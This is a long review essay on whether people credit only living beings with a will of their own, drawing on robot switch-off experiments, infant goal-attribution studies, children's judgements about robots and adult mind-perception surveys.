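# Do people credit only living beings with a will of their own, and do machines that voice desires change this?

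## The claim that only living beings have a will of their own

People explain much of what they see by wants and choices, as when they say that a child reaches for a cup because she wants to drink. They talk about objects in a similar way, saying that a car "refuses" to start on a cold morning. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the ascription of human mental states to something that is not human. Robots and chatbots can prompt it in a new way, because engineers can build them to say what they would like. Psychologists can study what people believe about such machines without settling the philosophical question of whether the machines really want anything. One claim that has circulated in research on robots is that people credit living beings, and hardly anything else, with a will of their own.

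*Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people could switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. People hesitated longer when the robot begged them to leave it on, especially if it had behaved like a plain machine until then. The researchers suggested that such a robot suddenly seems to have "an own will, which is usually only ascribed to living beings".

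### From a workshop call to a finding

Horstmann and colleagues cite *Shaping Human-Robot Interaction*, by Bartneck and Forlizzi, for the second half of that sentence. The work is a two-page call for a workshop at a human-computer interaction conference in Vienna in April 2004. Bartneck and Forlizzi predict that people will perceive a machine's autonomous actions as "intentional behavior which is usually only ascribed to living beings". They give no data or citations for this. Their sentence leads up to open questions, including whether robots will have the social status of creatures and whether they will become pets.

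Bartneck and Forlizzi later write that whenever artifacts show intentional behaviour, people tend to perceive them as characters or even as creatures. They credit this finding to Nass and Reeves, who do not appear in their list of six references. Even if the finding holds, it concerns how people perceive things that already look intentional, not how often people see intentions in things they regard as lifeless. The workshop did not set out to test anything either. On its web page, CHI2004's *Shaping Human-Robot Interaction* (2004), the organisers announce fifteen-minute talks and discussion groups, and they describe the social impact of intelligent robotic products as "largely unknown".

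The words "own will" do not occur in the call. Horstmann and colleagues quote the original sentence correctly when they set out their theory. In their introduction, however, they write that people usually ascribe autonomous behaviour concerning the robot's "own experiences and state" only to living beings, and by the discussion this has become an own will. A little later they cite the call again, with four other works, for the statement that autonomy "was found to be an important predictor" of how alive a robot seems, although Bartneck and Forlizzi had only made a prediction in passing.

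The change of wording matters. A player may read intention into a chess program's attack without supposing that the program has wishes of its own, so evidence about intentional-looking behaviour does not carry over to will. The experiment could have supplied some relevant evidence, because participants filled in a questionnaire on how animate the robot seemed, but the published analysis uses only their ratings of how likeable it was. Horstmann and colleagues therefore never check whether the people who saw a will in the robot also saw it as alive. They do present the robot's perceived will tentatively, as one possible explanation of the hesitation.

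This claim sounds plausible but has no data behind it, so support has to come from other studies. The claim needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can say whether those studies support it.

### What the claim could mean

The claim that people usually credit only living things with a will of their own means that they mainly credit living things and occasionally something else. It could still be true despite a good many exceptions, and its defenders should say how many. If "usually" were dropped, a single well-documented case of people crediting a lifeless thing with a will would refute the claim.

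"Will" is no clearer, since it covers several things that people might grant separately:

- A *desire* is a state of wanting something, and it needs no plan or choice. A dog that whines at the door wants to go out.
- An *intention* is a settled aim to do something. The dog's owner has one as soon as she reaches for her boots.
- *Free will*, in the everyday sense that most of the studies ask about, is the ability to choose by one's own wishes and to have chosen otherwise. The owner could have stayed on the sofa.
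- An *own will* consists of wants and choices that people take to start in the thing itself, and not in whoever built, programmed or moves it. A thermostat has none. It turns the heating on without help and works towards a temperature, but the temperature was the choice of whoever set the dial.

Horstmann and colleagues borrow a philosophical definition of free will, the "capacity of rational agents to choose a course of action from among various alternatives", which is a stricter standard than most owners would apply to a dog. But their account of the robot's plea closely fits the idea of a will of one's own. The origin of the objection, they write, "appears to be within the robot itself". They had scripted the plea, and an experimenter in another room controlled the robot. Because the appearance is what matters for the psychology, this report uses the term *expressed desire* for a machine's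 statement or behaviour that presents a want as the machine's own, whatever produced it.

Researchers who collect ratings often ask about *agency*, the capacity to plan, control oneself and act. They distinguish it from *experience*, the capacity to feel. A high rating for agency does not mean that raters credit a thing with a will of its own, because a thing can plan well on somebody else's behalf.

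The claim is that people take whatever they credit with a will to be alive, which leaves open how many living things have no will. A young sunflower, for example, turns with the sun all day and is plainly alive, yet hardly anyone supposes that it decides to. This does not refute the claim, but it suggests that life may not be the property that counts. *More Than Machines?* (Voss, 2021), a study of how people describe robots as animate or inanimate, quotes a distinction by Gobbini and colleagues, on which trees and mushrooms are alive without being agents, while robots can be agents without being alive. If people credit a will to things that move, sense and pursue goals, as animals do, they could credit one to a machine without thinking it alive. Such a machine might well have *animacy*, the appearance of being alive or acting by itself, which lifeless things can also have.

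### Four outcomes when a machine expresses a desire

Suppose a robot asks a woman not to switch it off. She may think it has neither a will nor life, and hear the request as a recording. She may think it has both, and feel that she is facing a creature. She may think it has a will but still regard it as a lifeless machine. Or she may say, when asked, that it has no will, yet leave it running or later explain that it "didn't want" her to switch it off.

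A person breaks the pattern only if she believes that a robot has a will of its own but is not alive. If she thinks it has neither a will nor life, she has not credited anything lifeless with a will. If she thinks it has both, she is wrong about the robot's biology, but she still credits a will only to things she takes to be alive. Horstmann and colleagues expected something like this last case, reasoning that people should perceive an objecting robot as alive and as having feelings and thoughts of its own.

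The claim is only interesting if "living beings" means what people *take* to be alive. If it meant what a biologist would count as living, then someone who granted a machine both life and a will would also break the pattern. A man who mistook a clockwork mouse for a real one and thought it wanted cheese would count as evidence against the claim, even though he had only misidentified the mouse.

One woman denies that the machine has a will but respects its wishes anyway. Whether she is an exception to the pattern depends on whether her denial or her respect reflects what she believes.

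One clear case of something that has a will but isn't alive disproves the claim that only living beings have a will. It has little effect on the weaker claim that people credit mainly living beings with a will, because it is one case among very many. The same person also attributes wants to her colleagues, her children, the dog and a wasp. The weaker claim would be in doubt only if machines made up a sizeable share of everything people credit with a will, so it matters how many such machines people meet as well as how convincing any one of them is.

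All this assumes that people can answer yes or no when asked whether a robot is alive, but some apparently cannot or would rather not. Voss has collected scholars' descriptions of robots as "neither alive nor not alive", "sort of alive", and "alive in some respects and not alive in other respects". Someone who holds such a view and also thinks the robot has a will falls somewhere between fitting and breaking the pattern of crediting only living beings with a will. A questionnaire that allows only yes or no will record her as doing one or the other.

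### Why separate averages cannot settle it

In a hypothetical study, researchers show a robot to 100 people. Thirty say that it has a will, and thirty say that it is alive. These totals don't show whether the people who credit the robot with a will also consider it alive, because the two groups of thirty may not be the same people.

| Invented case | Will and life | Will, no life | Life, no will | Neither |
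|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30 people gave both answers | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Half of them overlap | 15 | 15 | 15 | 55 |
| Different people gave each answer | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The pattern holds without exception in the top row but fails in the bottom row, where everyone who grants the robot a will denies that it is alive. The two totals are the same in all three cases, so if a researcher publishes only those totals, readers can't tell whether the pattern holds.

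When the totals differ, they show the minimum number of people who answered the two questions differently. If 50 people say the robot has a will and only 30 say it is alive, at least 20 must have said it has a will but is not alive. This doesn't work for average scores on a scale from one to seven, because a mean of 3.5 for will and 2.0 for life might come from almost any mixture of people. The study has to report both answers for each person, or at least cross-tabulate them.

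In an early study, *If robots make choices, are they alive?*, Nigam and Klahr (2000) showed children photographs of people, animals and artifacts and asked whether it was "silly or OK" to say, for instance, that a robot can think or is alive. They also asked about feelings and volition, which they defined as having desires or goals. For the robot, 26 per cent of the answers combined life with volition, 11 per cent volition without life, 4 per cent life without volition, and 60 per cent neither (figures are rounded). Of the answers that granted the robot desires or goals, about 70 per cent also called it alive, compared with just over half of those that granted it feelings. Volition was the best predictor of calling the robot alive, although Nigam and Klahr made no claim about which judgement leads to the other.

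That looks like a regularity with exceptions, and Nigam and Klahr's study would have been a better source for Horstmann and colleagues than the workshop call. They cite the study elsewhere in the same paper. Still, the support is thin. The table covers 28 children, from preschool to second grade, so 11 per cent is three children. Nigam and Klahr left out eleven fourth graders because all of them said that the robot was not alive. The omission makes sense in a study of what predicts "alive", but it removes the children who would be most useful for the present question. Any of them who credited the robot with volition would have broken the pattern, and the paper does not report their answers on volition.

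### What ratings, behaviour and wording show about belief

A child who answers the "silly or OK" question by accepting the sentence "a robot wants something" may be judging the sentence and not the robot. Adults' ratings have the same weakness. Voss cites Złotowski and colleagues, who warn that a person who rates a robot's expression as happy may mean only that the face would be a happy one on a human being. A question can also produce the belief it was meant to measure. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that when the psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether the sun follows them when they walk, his questions made them state as a belief something they had most likely never considered. Ratings show what a person will endorse on reflection, in the researcher's terms, while behaviour shows how she treats the machine at a particular moment,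 which she may do for various reasons. Someone who leaves a robot running may respect its wish, or may be curious, or afraid of breaking it. Airenti notes that people curse a door that will not open as if it resisted them on purpose, though they know it has no mental life. On her view, anthropomorphism belongs to the interaction and does not depend on what people believe about the thing. The wording people use is the weakest evidence of what they believe. The head of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said publicly in 2019 that over 80 per cent of owners name their machine. Voss, who reports the figure, holds that in most cases people who talk this way know full well that the robot is inanimate, but she adds that it remains hard to tell a playful metaphor from a real misunderstanding.

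For these reasons Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, urge researchers to separate mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and to measure each. Ratings have faults, but they are indispensable for testing whether people credit only living beings with a will. Crediting a machine with a will and denying that it is alive are separate judgements, and a person's hesitation to switch it off doesn't show whether they think it is alive. Hesitation can show that the machine's expressed desire affected them, even if they say on a questionnaire a minute later that it is not alive and has no will.

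## How infants and children decide what has goals

Babies cannot tell researchers whether they think a robot wants anything, so psychologists who study what babies see as having goals measure how long they look at events. Researchers usually show a baby the same event repeatedly until she loses interest and her looking time drops to a preset level, a decline called habituation. They then change one thing about the event. If the baby looks longer again, she has noticed the change. By comparing responses to different changes, researchers can work out what the baby had been keeping track of.

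### Hands, rods and boxes

Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, used this procedure to test whether infants see a reach as a movement through space or as an attempt to get a particular thing. An actor reached for and grasped one of two toys. Once the infants had habituated, Woodward switched the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy as before. Infants who had registered only the arm's movement should have looked longer at the new path. Instead, nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

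When a rod about the size of the actor's arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show the pattern. Woodward also tested six-month-olds with an object whose digits moved to grasp the toy. They did not show the pattern either, so looking and acting roughly like a hand was evidently not enough.

Toddlers make a similar distinction in their actions. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) had eighteen-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull the ends off a dumbbell. The children then did what the adult had apparently been trying to do. Other children, who watched a mechanical device trace the same movements, did not complete the act. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people in terms of the goals and intentions behind their visible actions.

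Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, doubted that the toddlers were inferring anyone's intentions. Children may pull at a dumbbell with loose ends no matter who has just handled it, so they added conditions that drew attention to what can be done with the objects and to how close together their parts were. Their explanation is reasonable, but it fits the results with the machine less well. If the dumbbell alone had prompted the children to pull, those who watched the machine should have pulled the dumbbell apart too, unless the machine distracted them.

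Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) found in *Goal attribution without agency cues* that infants attribute goals even when no person is in sight, although the evidence above suggests that they reserve goals for people. As Flanagan and Kushnir (2022) describe the experiment in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, nine-month-olds watched a figure that moved by itself jump over a barrier to reach the other side. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer if the figure still jumped, which they had seen many times, but not if it went straight across, which was new. They apparently expected it to take the shortest route available, which makes sense only if they had connected its movement with a destination.

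Six-month-olds did not react this way. In a second experiment, Csibra and colleagues found that nine-month-olds could interpret a movement as goal-directed even without cues such as self-propulsion. So self-propulsion cannot be the only cue infants use to decide what has goals.

Later studies found that even younger infants attribute goals. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes an experiment by Luo in which three-month-olds watched a self-propelled box go repeatedly to a cone, and showed heightened interest when it approached a different object instead. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (Csibra, 2008) identifies variability of behaviour as the most important behavioural cue to a goal. An object that reaches the same place by different routes as circumstances change appears to have a goal.

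These findings conflict with Woodward's and Meltzoff's, because a rod and a box are equally lifeless. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* contrasts two ways of reconciling them. On the "narrow scope" view, infants of six and nine months see goals only in very familiar actions, such as grasping. On the "wide scope" view, they will credit almost anything with a goal if it varies its route to the same end and has a noticeable effect when it gets there, and earlier experiments with unfamiliar actions found no goal attribution because they lacked those cues. That would explain why infants saw no goal in the rod's movement, which was the same on every trial. It does not by itself explain why they saw a goal in the hand's movement, since the hand didn't vary its route either. Perhaps infants have watched hands reach for things from all directions since birth and don't need to see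 that variation again in the experiment.

Experience with an action can help infants see its goal. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reviews an experiment in which three-month-olds, who can barely grasp, wore mittens that stuck to toys. After some practice, they expected an adult in the same kind of mitten to keep reaching for the same toy. Infants without this practice did not, and in a follow-up, neither did infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens. However, infants also attribute goals to boxes, and Robson and Kuhlmeier point to experiments in which infants saw goals in actions that no human body could perform. The evidence therefore fits better with the view that infants can attribute goals to things unlike themselves, although experience clearly helps them understand what hands are doing.

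Infants respond to robots in some of the ways they respond to people. According to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, twelve-month-olds follow the gaze of a humanoid robot, but unlike with a person, they do not expect to find an object where it is looking. Toddlers seem to understand more readily what a robot is looking at if it speaks or if they have first seen it interact with adults.

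Infants' responses to the box don't show that they credit a lifeless thing with a will. Robson and Kuhlmeier use "goal attribution" to mean an expectation about the target and nature of another's action, and a baby can form that expectation without supposing that the box wants anything. According to Torabian and Grossman, Csibra and colleagues themselves hold that infants under one year take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to its purpose and to the obstacles in the way, and that children add desires and beliefs only later. Others dispute how much later, since some experiments suggest that infants of about ten months already take account of what a puppet has seen. Even if a three-month-old did think that the box wanted the cone, nobody could ask her whether she thought it was alive. She may see a box that moves by itself as a kind of animal, and if so, she fits the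 pattern that people credit only living things with a will.

### Seeing an agent without seeing life

Adults who watch moving shapes know that the shapes are not alive, but they still tend to describe them as if they were. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric figures, and viewers described it as a story about characters. When one triangle vibrated close to another, for instance, they saw a fight. Hofrichter, Mueller and Rutherford (2021), in *Children's Perception of Animacy*, cite work in which adults struggled to describe such films without anthropomorphic terms.

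Very simple displays can produce this impression. Torabian and Grossman describe experiments by Tremoulet and Feldman in which a single line segment moved in a straight line across an empty background and then changed direction. The segment looked more animate if it also turned to face its new direction. In a demonstration by Gao and colleagues, arrowheads drifted at random around a screen but always pointed at one target, and viewers saw them as a pack of wolves hunting.

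Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, argues from findings like these that seeing something as animate means seeing it as an agent, a thing that behaves rather than merely moves, and has little to do with whether it is alive. Like Gobbini and colleagues, whose distinction Voss quotes, he points to plants as living things that are not agents and robots as agents that are not alive. Westfall concedes that a Venus flytrap looks animate, as does a plant in a time-lapse film, but argues that if vision were detecting life, it would still be missing nearly every plant people ordinarily see. In his view, people see a thing as animate before they make any judgement about its mind. This draws their attention to things worth understanding in terms of beliefs and desires, and they then start looking for those beliefs and desires.

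Until recently, nearly everything that behaved like an agent was an animal. If Westfall is right, this overlap may be why people have seemed to credit only living beings with a will.

Critics can reply that people see only certain shapes and patterns of motion and then infer an agent, which Westfall calls the austere view. He answers that the response is too quick and too hard to suppress to be an inference. People asked to look towards whichever of two pictures contains an animal can do so reliably within about 120 milliseconds. In a different experiment, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds to look at a diamond whose odd colour they already knew. When players had to steer a cursor away from a pursuer, they did worst if irrelevant arrowheads on the screen pointed at the cursor, although they had every reason to ignore the arrowheads.

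This shows that the effect is perceptual, but not that people perceive agency. A visual system that merely reacted to things pointing toward it would have the same trouble with the arrowheads. Westfall accepts this distinction and argues separately that perceiving agency best explains how the perceptual response works and what it is useful for.

There is also evidence that patterns of motion aren't the whole explanation. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1995), in *Distinguishing Between Animates And Inanimates*, report an experiment by Spelke and colleagues in which seven-month-olds watched two tall objects approach each other and change direction. The infants looked longer if the objects turned back without touching, as though that needed explaining. They showed no such preference when two people did the same. The motion was the same in both cases, so the infants must have taken account of what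 was moving. Gelman and colleagues take this as evidence that infants apply principles about causes, and they reject accounts on which infants simply perceive animacy. Their work therefore counts against the austere view's reliance on motion, but it doesn't support the perceptual theory Westfall wants.

One of those principles, which Gelman and colleagues call the "innards principle," bears directly on the idea of having a will of one's own. Infants treat certain natural objects as if something inside the objects made them move. The principle does not specify what that something is, so children have to learn from their culture whether it is, for example, muscles, a soul or a battery.

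### What children mean by "alive"

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them what is alive. Piaget did so in the 1920s and concluded that young children are animists, meaning that they attribute life and consciousness to inanimate objects. *Imagining Others' Minds* (Severson and Woodard, 2018) opens with one of his observations, of a girl who always brought home several pebbles, never just one, so that none would be lonely. Later researchers found that Piaget had underestimated young children, who by age three can distinguish animate from inanimate things by their movement, biology and psychology.

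The girl with the pebbles may have been pretending, in which case she did not really credit a pebble with a will. Some psychologists have suggested that children are rarely animistic except in play. Severson and Woodard think that children often mean it, particularly when they ascribe psychological characteristics. They questioned ninety children aged five, seven and nine, and found that those who liked to impersonate animals, people or machines were also more likely to attribute inner states to technology and inanimate nature. Children who often played with an invisible friend were the most likely to do so. This correlation is consistent with both views, because a child with a lively imagination may believe more or may only pretend more.

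Children's answers are also hard to interpret because children do not always use the word "alive" as a biologist would. Some studies find that most five-year-olds call both plants and animals living, but in others children of nine or ten still did not classify plants consistently. A child who does not call trees alive may be using the word to mean something closer to "does things". If so, she will also call alive whatever she credits with goals, and her answers will almost automatically support the claim that people credit only living beings with goals.

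There is some evidence that children infer life from goals. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, cite earlier research in which young children correctly judged plants and animals to be living when they detected movement towards a goal. Flanagan and Kushnir list Opfer's often-cited 2002 study of this kind of movement among findings that cues that matter to infants still prompt rich inferences about intentions, minds and emotions at later ages.

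Children can therefore end up crediting goals only to things they consider alive, if they take goal-directed movement as a sign of life. A child might see an unfamiliar blob go after something and conclude from this that it is alive. A researcher who records her answers will find another case of a will ascribed to a living thing, even though the child saw the goal first. If she had needed to be sure the blob was alive before seeing a goal, as the claim about living beings might suggest, she would have credited it with neither a goal nor life.

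In *There's something inside*, Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021) tested whether children think of a thing as an animal when they see it move by itself. They showed 92 four-year-olds videos of two puppets, one covered in fur and the other in feathers. One puppet moved across a stage apparently under its own power, and a person's hand pushed and pulled the other. The children then chose between three "X-rays" of each puppet, which showed biological insides, clockwork or nothing at all. Twenty chose "nothing" for the puppet that moved itself and 31 for the one moved by hand, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Children who chose some kind of insides did not favor biological ones. Across both puppets, they picked clockwork 74 times and biological insides 59 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

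The children had some knowledge of what animals contain, but it was patchy. Given a photograph of a sheep, 45 of them chose biological insides, more than guessing would predict, but 24 thought the sheep was empty. Kominsky and colleagues also mention that four-year-olds have seen many furry toys with motors, which might have made them unsure about the puppets. Even so, the result is close to what the innards principle predicts. Four-year-olds expected a source of movement inside the puppets and had no settled view on whether it was flesh or machinery.

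The children were more likely to attribute an inner cause to a puppet that moved itself than to one that somebody moved, and they did not have to think the puppet was an animal first. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to the idea that a will is something's own. However, an inner cause of movement is much less than a desire, since a clock's movement also has an inner cause.

### Robots, life and mind

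Researchers can use robots to ask about life and mind separately, because a child may credit a robot with one and not the other. Flanagan and Kushnir cite Jipson and Gelman (2007), among other studies, for the finding that children between four and fifteen believe that various robots and voice assistants can think and can be upset. Severson and Woodard add that children attribute psychological states to technologies they judge to be non-biological. They take this to mean that anthropomorphism depends on how people think about minds, not on how they think about biology.

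Goldman and colleagues put both kinds of question to 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds over video calls. Each child saw two robots, an unfamiliar animal such as a tapir, and an unfamiliar artefact such as a voice recorder. The robots were Nao, the humanoid that Horstmann and colleagues used in their switching-off experiment, and Dash, a blue, rounded machine on wheels with a single eye. In one task, the children chose between a mechanical part, such as gears, and a biological part, such as a heart, four times for each item. In an interview, they said whether each item could talk, had feelings, could think and was alive. A child who guessed throughout would score about two in every cell of the table.

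| Average score out of four | Nao | Dash | Animal | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts chosen, age three | 1.96 | 2.21 | 1.59 | 2.34 |
| Mechanical parts chosen, age five | 3.16 | 3.27 | 0.47 | 3.38 |
| "Yes" answers in the interview, age three | 2.21 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| "Yes" answers in the interview, age five | 1.93 | 1.42 | 2.91 | 0.47 |

Three-year-olds did slightly better than guessing on the insides of animals and artefacts, but they did not know what was inside a robot. Their interview answers were at chance for everything, although 73 per cent said that the animal was alive. Five-year-olds were confident that both robots, Dash and the more human-looking Nao, were mechanical. They mostly denied that Dash could think, feel or talk, but split roughly evenly on whether Nao could. They also split roughly evenly on whether each robot was alive, although 93 per cent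 called the animal alive and 84 per cent said that the artefact was not.

Goldman and colleagues suggest that the five-year-olds were confused about Nao, but the children may have disagreed with each other more than they were individually unsure. If each child had answered the four questions at random, the scores for Nao would have clustered around two, with a standard deviation of about one. The actual standard deviation was 1.5, which means that many children said yes to most of the questions and many others said no to most of them. The four answers therefore tended to go together, as they would if children who thought the robot had a mind also thought it was alive. But the published averages don't show how closely "alive" went with the other three answers, so they can't establish that.

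At least 19 of the 45 five-year-olds called the robot Nao alive, and 34 chose mechanical parts for its insides in at least three of the four trials, so at least eight did both. Goldman and colleagues had expected children who said that a robot was not alive to choose more mechanical parts for it, but they found no correlation. Some five-year-olds, it seems, think a thing can be mechanical inside and still be alive. When such a child says that the robot is alive and can think, it is unclear whether she credits it with a mind because she believes it is alive or calls it alive because it seems to have a mind.

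Goldman and colleagues also varied what the robots did. In a video of about eight seconds, one robot moved towards a ball and the other moved away from one. Contrary to their prediction, this made no difference to either task. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that visible goals make children call things alive. The researchers acknowledge that the goal may have been unclear to the children. A robot that rolls away from a ball may also look as if it is avoiding it, which is itself a goal.

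As children grow older, their judgements about a robot's body change more than their judgements about its mind. In the studies that Flanagan and Kushnir review, children between three and six think that robots can feel hunger and pain. Children between seven and fifteen deny this, but even those well into that age range say that robots can think and be upset. Children also change which behaviour they treat as a sign of life. In a study of robotic pets that Goldman and colleagues describe, younger children were more likely to call a pet alive if it did not respond to their actions, while older children were more likely to do so if it did.

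If these trends hold, older children should break the pattern most often, because they are more certain that a robot is not alive but have not entirely stopped crediting it with a mind. The fourth graders whom Nigam and Klahr left out might have shown whether this is true. The studies behind these trends cannot show it, because they mostly asked different children different questions.

Goldman and colleagues also did not ask whether the robots wanted anything. Thinking and feeling are not the same as wanting, and a child who says that a robot can think may be impressed that it knows the way to the ball. The wording of a question also affects the answers, especially with young children. Hofrichter and colleagues showed children a red dot chasing one or two green ones. When they asked five-year-olds what they had seen, about a third of what the children said was in animate terms. When they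 asked what the dots "were doing", the share rose to 80 per cent. Seven- and nine-year-olds used mostly animate terms either way. The younger children may not have noticed the chase until the question suggested it, or they may have noticed it but thought that the adult wanted to hear about colours. Hofrichter and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

A direct question about wanting would mean something different to a child than to an adult, because children's idea of the will is still changing. Flanagan and Kushnir report that four-year-olds know that a person cannot choose to fly, but also think that nobody can choose to resist a tempting food or overcome a strong fear. For them, a desire produces the action. As they get older, they increasingly accept that someone can want to do a thing and decide against it. A four-year-old who says that a robot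 wants the ball may therefore be granting it a desire without anything that an adult would call free will. Neither the films of moving shapes nor the interviews test whether she thinks the desire is the robot's own. Experiments in which children predict whether a robot will depart from its programming come closer to testing this.

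## Which beings and things adults credit with desires and free will

Adults can answer long questionnaires, so researchers can ask them about the same capacity in a dog, a robot, a company and a rock. A low rating for a robot means little without ratings of other things, such as a fish, to compare it with. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, Knobe (2011) asks the reader to imagine looking at a human being, a fish, a toaster and a printer cartridge, and remarks that one distinction among them is especially noticeable. But besides being alive, the human being and the fish move about and sense things, and nobody built them for a purpose. Plants, gods, companies and robots are more useful cases because each has some of these properties and lacks others.

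### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed surveys through a website. Each version of the survey covered a single question, and 18 versions covered mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. People who picked the pain survey compared 13 characters in all 78 possible pairs, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. The characters were a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet.

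Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities formed one group, experience, while self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others formed a second, agency. Participants credited God with much agency and little experience. According to the summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet had moderate agency, between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and about as much experience as the dead woman.

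Desire was linked slightly more to experience, where the robot scored close to zero, than to agency. Factor analysis gives each question a "loading" on each group, usually between −1 and 1, which shows how closely the answers follow that group. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, report loadings of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency for hunger, compared with 0.76 and 0.64 for desire. When Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 adults, the loadings for desire were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.63. The wording may partly explain why desire was linked to agency as well. Gray and colleagues had defined it as "longing or hoping for things", and hoping takes some thought about the future, which wanting something does not require.

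The study is weaker evidence about will than its fame suggests. None of the surveys asked about free will or choice, or whether a character was alive. Respondents also only compared characters, so Kismet could score higher on agency than the frog even if everyone thought neither could make plans, as long as they thought Kismet came a little closer. The description of the robot also favored it by telling respondents that Kismet perceives social signals and delivers "his own signals" back to people, which makes Kismet sound like someone with something of his own to convey.

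The use of comparisons also makes the findings about religious belief harder to interpret. Respondents with stronger beliefs rated God higher on agency and rated the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman lower. They may have thought less of the dog's ability to plan, or the lower ratings may result from the comparison method. A respondent who puts God far ahead in every pair that includes God lowers the average score of each character paired with God, even if her opinion of that character is the same as other people's.

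### Free will next to hunger

Weisman and colleagues had a more basic objection to the method, which was that comparing beings may not show which capacities people connect. One person may rank a dog above a robot for joy, and another may rank the dog above the robot for pain, without either of them connecting joy with pain. The researchers therefore had each participant judge a single being on forty capacities. They asked about particular sensations, emotions and abilities because, Weisman told Stanford News (2017), most people find deep questions such as "What does it mean to be alive?" hard to answer.

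In the first of four studies, 200 American adults rated a beetle's capacities and 205 rated a robot's, on a scale from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). Weisman and colleagues chose these two because people disagree about what either can do, and because one is an animal and the other an artefact. This time factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which they call body, heart and mind. Body covers states such as hunger, pain and tiredness. Heart covers emotions such as pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong, and mind covers perceiving, remembering and working toward a goal.

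The researchers were surprised to find free will grouped with bodily capacities. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, reproduces this grouping in its entry *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life*, which lists free will, desires and intentions with hunger and pain. The loadings from the first study show how accurate that list is.

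| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Having free will | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Having desires | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Having intentions | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Making choices | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Working toward a goal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Free will and desires were grouped with the body in all four studies, even the last, which covered 21 beings and things, from a stapler to an adult human. Intentions belong there less clearly, and Weisman and colleagues describe them as spread fairly evenly over the three groups. A worse problem is that the published list also puts "doing computations" under body. That item had a loading of −0.73 in the first study, which means that people who credited a thing with computing tended to deny that it got hungry. Simply adding up the items on the list would therefore wrongly count computing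 as a sign of having a body.

Such a grouping does not show that people think robots have the capacities in it. Free will and hunger could go together even if hardly anyone thought that robots had either, just as shoe size and height go together among toddlers without making any toddler tall. Weisman and colleagues report roughly this pattern. Their participants rejected free will for robots, but quite strongly endorsed some other capacities, such as seeing things and sensing temperatures.

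The grouping also does not show that people who grant a robot free will think it gets hungry. The researchers analysed the answers about beetles and robots together, so any two capacities that people grant to beetles and deny to robots will seem to belong together. Suppose everyone who rated the beetle credited it with hunger and free will, and everyone who rated the robot credited it with neither. The two capacities would then be perfectly correlated, even though nobody had connected them.

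Analysing the robot ratings separately would come closer to answering the question. Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyse each character separately, but decided, reasonably given their aims, that this would miss the differences between beetles and robots. When they do run the separate analyses, the most reliable result is a division between emotions and perceptions. They do not mention free will grouping with hunger in these analyses, so it remains open whether the few people who gave a robot free will also thought of it as having a body and needs. Hunger would also be only a stand-in for life, which was not among the forty capacities.

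Weisman and colleagues offered a speculative explanation after seeing this surprising result. Philosophers use "free will" for something like rational self-determination, but they suggest that in everyday speech it may mean the ability to start doing something without outside causes or constraints. People may connect that ability with bodies because animals move by themselves. If so, participants were thinking of something close to having a will of their own, rather than the ability to weigh options.

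The answers about choosing lend it some support. Making choices was grouped with perception and memory rather than with free will, which suggests that people don't see free will as simply the ability to choose. In *Children’s intuitions about the structure of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) used simpler questions, which people answered with "no", "kinda" or "yes". Among the 200 adults in that study, "make choices" and "decide what to do" both fell into the group of perceptual and cognitive abilities, and adults rated the robot slightly higher than the beetle on that group as a whole. The study had no question about free will, but the two studies together suggest that many people would see nothing odd in a robot that decides what to do and has no free will. They may assume that somebody else gave it its aims.

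The position of free will is less stable than the four studies suggest. When Weisman and colleagues used the older method of comparing characters in pairs, their forty capacities fell into the earlier two groups, experience and agency, instead of three. Free will loaded almost equally on both (0.58 on agency and 0.57 on experience), while desires went mainly with experience and choices mainly with agency. With both methods, free will was closer to hunger and pain than making choices was.

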